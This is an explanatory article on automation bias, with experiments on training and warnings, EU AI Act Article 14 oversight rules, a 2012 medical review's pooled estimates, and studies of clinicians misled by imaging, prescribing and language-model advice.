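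Training reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract reports that omission errors fell. But Skitka's report to NASA gives the averages for commission errors, and the journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) agrees with it, so the abstract probably confused the two. The difference makes sense because an instruction on the screen can remind a trained person of the lesson, whereas an event the aid has missed comes with no such reminder. To catch it, they have to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight while also operating the joystick.

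A reminder at the moment of decision did not reduce commission errors. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and they made as many of these errors as the other crews. This may be because the word appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so it didn't help crews tell which instructions to check.

In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who had read a warning about possible system errors checked the aid's output more than the control group and rated their own decisions more highly. Across all participants, those who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This correlation does not establish that the warning led to better choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better.

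Experiencing an aid's failure may teach people more than having one described to them. The AutoCAMS students who had seen the aid fail early on followed its later wrong diagnosis less often than the others. None of these experiments compared the two methods on the same task to show which works better. They also measured the effects within a session or so of training, while people in real jobs may use an aid for years.

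### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law now relies on some of these remedies. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Companies that provide these systems must enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

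The student experiment partly supports this approach, since awareness reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People who are aware of the bias do not necessarily avoid it, as the trained students could presumably have described the errors they went on to make. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with requirements of this kind. A quiz would show whether overseers know about automation bias, but testing whether they resist it would require observing what they do when the system is wrong.

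The duty also falls mainly on the provider. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The experiments on accountability and loafing support the concern about context. The provider has little control over whether staff are held accountable for speed or accuracy, how many other tasks they have, or whether they get individual feedback, because the organisation using the system decides these things.

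These rules do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists delays in preparing technical standards among the reasons. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), providers and organisations that use AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which could include teaching them about automation bias.

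The European Commission's *Article 14* also contains a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This gives each of them a veto, which the co-pilots in the student experiment did not have. The rule can stop a false match, but it doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone.

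The rule's protection depends on what "separately" means in practice. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Two checkers who judge independently would let 4% through, but if the second always adopts the first one's verdict, 20% would still get through. *Article 14* does not specify whether the second checker may see that verdict, and Cymek's experiments suggest that hiding it would help maintain the second checker's effort. Even then, both would start from the system's proposed match, so the same plausible error could mislead them both. The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where a second check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

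## How large is the effect in medicine, and what did the 2012 review establish?

In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias with a focus on healthcare. They estimated that wrong advice makes a clinician about 26% more likely to decide wrongly. The estimate comes from four small studies, three of them on reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Findings from other medical studies range from doctors changing a correct answer to a wrong one in 3% of cases to radiologists' accuracy falling by 60 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

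### How the review chose its studies

Goddard (2012) describes the search in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, the doctoral thesis that contains the review. Between September 2009 and January 2010, Goddard searched five databases for papers that combined automation or decision support with human behaviour and error, in any field and from any year. The search found 13,821 papers. Screening by title and abstract left 467, and Goddard selected 119 of those for full reading. The final set of 74 papers included nine found through citations and one found through personal correspondence. To check the selection, a second reader screened a sample of 100 abstracts and picked all 13 that the first reader had picked, plus four more.

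Goddard included only studies that measured what people did with an aid's advice. The review excluded technical papers, papers not in English, studies that looked only at final outcomes such as patients' health, and studies of groups. It therefore covers only individuals working with an aid, although hospital teams make many decisions together. Of the 74 studies, about 30 concerned healthcare and 26 aviation. Few set out to study automation bias, and few stated how often the aid was wrong.

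### The pooled analysis

Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that compared clinicians who had wrong advice with clinicians who had none. Hillson, Tsai and Southern each led a study in which doctors read ECGs with or without a computer's incorrect interpretation. In Sowan's study, nurses tried to spot errors in giving medication, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

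| Study | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Clinicians erred 26% more often with wrong advice than without it (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% interval 1.11 to 1.44). The error rate without the wrong advice was already high, so the increase amounted to 12 percentage points. Most of the clinicians who erred with wrong advice would probably have erred anyway.

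The studies all found effects in the same direction, but the interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if every decision were independent. Tsai's 360 decisions came from only 30 doctors, and a doctor who misreads one ECG is more likely to misread another. Southern's figures have a similar problem. Goddard's text describes 56 cases with the computer's interpretation and 49 without, exactly half the totals in the pooled table, so the analysis probably counted two judgments per case.

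The choice of studies may also have raised the estimate. Goddard introduces the four as papers that found lower accuracy with wrong advice. If studies were included only if they found the effect, the pooled figure will be too high, and the review mentions other studies that looked for automation bias and found none. Four studies are also too few to test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

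Sowan's study fits least well, because a handwritten order differs from a computer-generated one in more than the advice. Leaving it out hardly changes the result, since the other three studies give a ratio of about 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44). Those three are fair evidence that a wrong computer interpretation causes extra errors even when the doctor can check it against the tracing, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect is in the rest of medicine.

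*Black Box Warning* describes a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs. Some of those clinicians might have misread the ECG without the computer, but the study shows that such errors affect patients' treatment.

### Negative consultations

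The pooled analysis cannot show which clinicians changed their minds because of the aid. To measure this, researchers ask each person for an answer before and after they see the advice. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the case is called a negative consultation. Goddard considered negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias and found four studies that reported them, with rates from 6% to 11% of cases.

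In Friedman's 1999 study of diagnosis, the aid helped in 12% of cases, where the correct diagnosis was present only after the consultation. It did harm in 6%, for a net gain of 6 percentage points. Berner's 2003 study found 21 negative consultations in 272 cases, or 8%. In Westbrook's 2005 study, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, while 7% of all cases went from right to wrong. Since only 29% of answers were right at first, clinicians lost about a quarter of their initially correct answers.

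The 11% comes from McKibbon's 2006 study, in which physicians chose electronic information sources and looked up the answers themselves. Being misled by such a source is a hazard, but it is hardly a case of letting an aid replace the search for information. Also, people sometimes abandon a correct answer simply because they are asked again, and none of the four studies had a control group to account for this.

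The rate also depends heavily on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time unaided. If the aid is wrong in a tenth of those cases and doctors always follow it, 7% of all cases will be negative consultations. If the aid is wrong in half of them and doctors follow it one time in five, the result is again 7%. The same rate can result from complete deference or considerable scepticism, so similar rates in different studies don't show that clinicians were similarly biased.

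### What made errors more or less likely

Eight papers in the review linked experience to reliance. People with less experience of a task tended to rely too much on the aid, but they could also benefit most from it. Experience with a particular aid could increase over-reliance, and one study found that people monitored a system less well as they got used to it.

In three experiments, people who were confident in their own judgment relied less on aids, and in another study, physicians were more likely to accept advice when they doubted their diagnosis. Goddard thought trust in the aid was possibly the strongest influence. It was among the most studied, though much of that research concerned complacency in monitoring tasks rather than decisions about patients. Heavy workload usually seemed to increase reliance, but in one study people performed better when the trials were harder, perhaps because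 they looked more closely.

There was little evidence for remedies, and most design recommendations each rested on a single experiment. One experiment found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when it displayed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one fixed figure for the whole system. Berner found that physicians were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if the screen displayed it prominently. Another study suggested that showing the state of a system is safer than issuing a command, because a command lets a hurried user skip a step. Results for accountability and training were mixed, as they were in the aviation and student experiments.

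One study in the review found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when they understood how it reasoned. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Missed cancers and wrong prescriptions

Mammography software allows a clear test for omission errors because researchers can identify the cancers it failed to mark. AuntMinnieEurope reports that a British trial of such software, with 50 readers and 180 cases, including 60 cancers, found no overall effect on detection. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) followed up the trial in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, concentrating on cases in which the software was wrong. By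 the figures usually given for their study, readers found 46% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 21% with it.

Another study, described by Patient Care Online, found a smaller drop. Radiologists detected 37.4% of the cancers the software left unmarked when they worked without it and 30.1% when they used it, while their detection of marked cancers barely changed (82.7% and 83.1%). In both studies, people found fewer than half of the unmarked cancers even without the software. Readers could check the software against the images, but this meant searching the whole image again for cancers that were hard to see. False marks may also have distracted readers and caused some of the extra misses.

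*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured errors of omission and commission in 120 Australian medical students. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients, and each patient's list included one drug that was unsafe for them. For three patients, the system gave correct alerts. For another three, it missed the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one. For the last three, it gave no alerts. Students could use a standard drug reference throughout, and the researchers told them always to check the alerts against it.

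| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Alerts were thus wrong for half of the patients who had them, although the students had heard that the system was "highly accurate" and only occasionally incorrect. That gave them some reason to rely on it, but they also knew that the reference took precedence if the two conflicted, much as the W/PANES students knew to trust the gauges.

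Correct alerts prevented about 0.43 errors per patient, and wrong ones added about 0.86. If both types of error did equal harm, the system would do more harm than good once it was wrong for more than roughly a third of patients. In practice the limit would be lower, because most real prescriptions contain no dangerous drug for a correct alert to flag. Most of the students had never trained on an electronic prescribing system, and experienced doctors might do better.

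### How hard the advice is to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the literature and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Many researchers had thought it arose only when people had several tasks to do at once, like pilots or the students with a joystick. The single tasks were usually diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the bias depends on the mental load of the decision, and that extra tasks and difficult checking can both add to that load.

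The idea helps explain the medical findings. A pilot can check an engine-fire warning by glancing at a few instruments, but a clinician checking a computer's reading of an ECG or a mammogram has to do the whole interpretation personally. An aid saves less effort when checking it properly means repeating more of the original task.

The evidence is indirect, because tasks that are hard to check differ from other tasks in many ways, and Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had tested the bias against a control condition. The prescribing experiment was designed to vary the difficulty within one task. Some patient cases had six pieces of information and others had 17, and students were sometimes interrupted to calculate a dose. Neither change affected how often they followed the alerts. But students without alerts made about as many omissions with the longer cases as with the shorter ones,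 so the longer cases may not have been hard enough to test the theory. The logs from AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation, are better evidence for the theory, since operators checked less thoroughly when a diagnosis took more steps to verify.

### Radiologists and pathologists

A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found some of the largest effects in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

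Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the gap reflects the loss of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. A comparison with unaided radiologists would probably show a smaller effect. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram, but they had no second source to settle whether it was correct.

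Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) included unaided judgments in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the extended report of the pathology experiment that philosophers have used as an example of strong automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts could zoom in and see which cells the system had counted, but they had a ten-second limit on half of the images.

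On average, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But pathologists also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one type of DNA test. At that threshold, 38 of 560 assisted estimates replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, and 29 did the reverse. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average but slightly worsen the decisions based on them.

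Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias, and take its agreement with the 6% to 11% in the 2012 review as a sign that the effect is robust. That agreement could be a coincidence, as the example of the doctors who are right 70% of the time shows. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who put a sample at 27% one week could easily put it at 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happened.

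There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the time limit. But under the limit, the estimates in those cases were further from the truth, and experts gave the AI's figure more weight. Across all the images, they gave it nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, so this alone isn't evidence of bias. More worryingly, they still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

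### Advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested it directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictional patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians did not have to use the recommendations and could also consult conventional sources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

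Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six patients, but only three had altered recommendations. If the flawed advice did not affect scores on the other three, the drop on the altered cases was about 28 points.

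The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show that flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below their unaided level.

Giving doctors sources to check is an obvious remedy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Based on the published counts, CORA's answer was wrong in about one case in eight.

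The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. These 23 negative consultations made up 3% of the 736 decisions. But a physician could be misled only when they were right and CORA was wrong, which happened 48 times. In 17 of those cases, or 35%, they gave up the correct answer. Anyone comparing studies therefore needs to know whether a rate is a share of all decisions or only of those in which the physician could be misled.

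Whether the citations seemed to support the answer made a large difference:

- When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases.
- When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23.

These physicians had looked at the evidence offered, so they hadn't simply failed to check. But the same system supplies both the answer and its citations, and a source can appear to support a wrong answer. The experiment does not prove that the citations caused the errors, because a physician already inclined to accept the answer may have judged its citations more favorably.

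Physicians rejected good advice more often than they lost a correct answer to bad advice. CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 cases, and in 61 of them the physician still did not end up with the correct answer. Bad advice cost physicians 17 correct answers. A warning that made them more sceptical of everything CORA produced could easily have lowered their accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a similar problem in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

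Both CORA's physicians and the pathologists had formed a view before they saw the AI's answer. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it first. Experiments that ask for an unaided answer first may therefore underestimate the bias in clinics where the AI's output is already on the screen.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, so doctors will have fewer chances to be misled. On recent case reports, CORA answered 62.2% of questions correctly when it ran on Llama 4 and 80.5% when it ran on GPT-5. But doctors who are used to a nearly perfect system may be less prepared for the mistakes that remain.

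Evidence from working clinics is still scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but the comparison could easily miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion.
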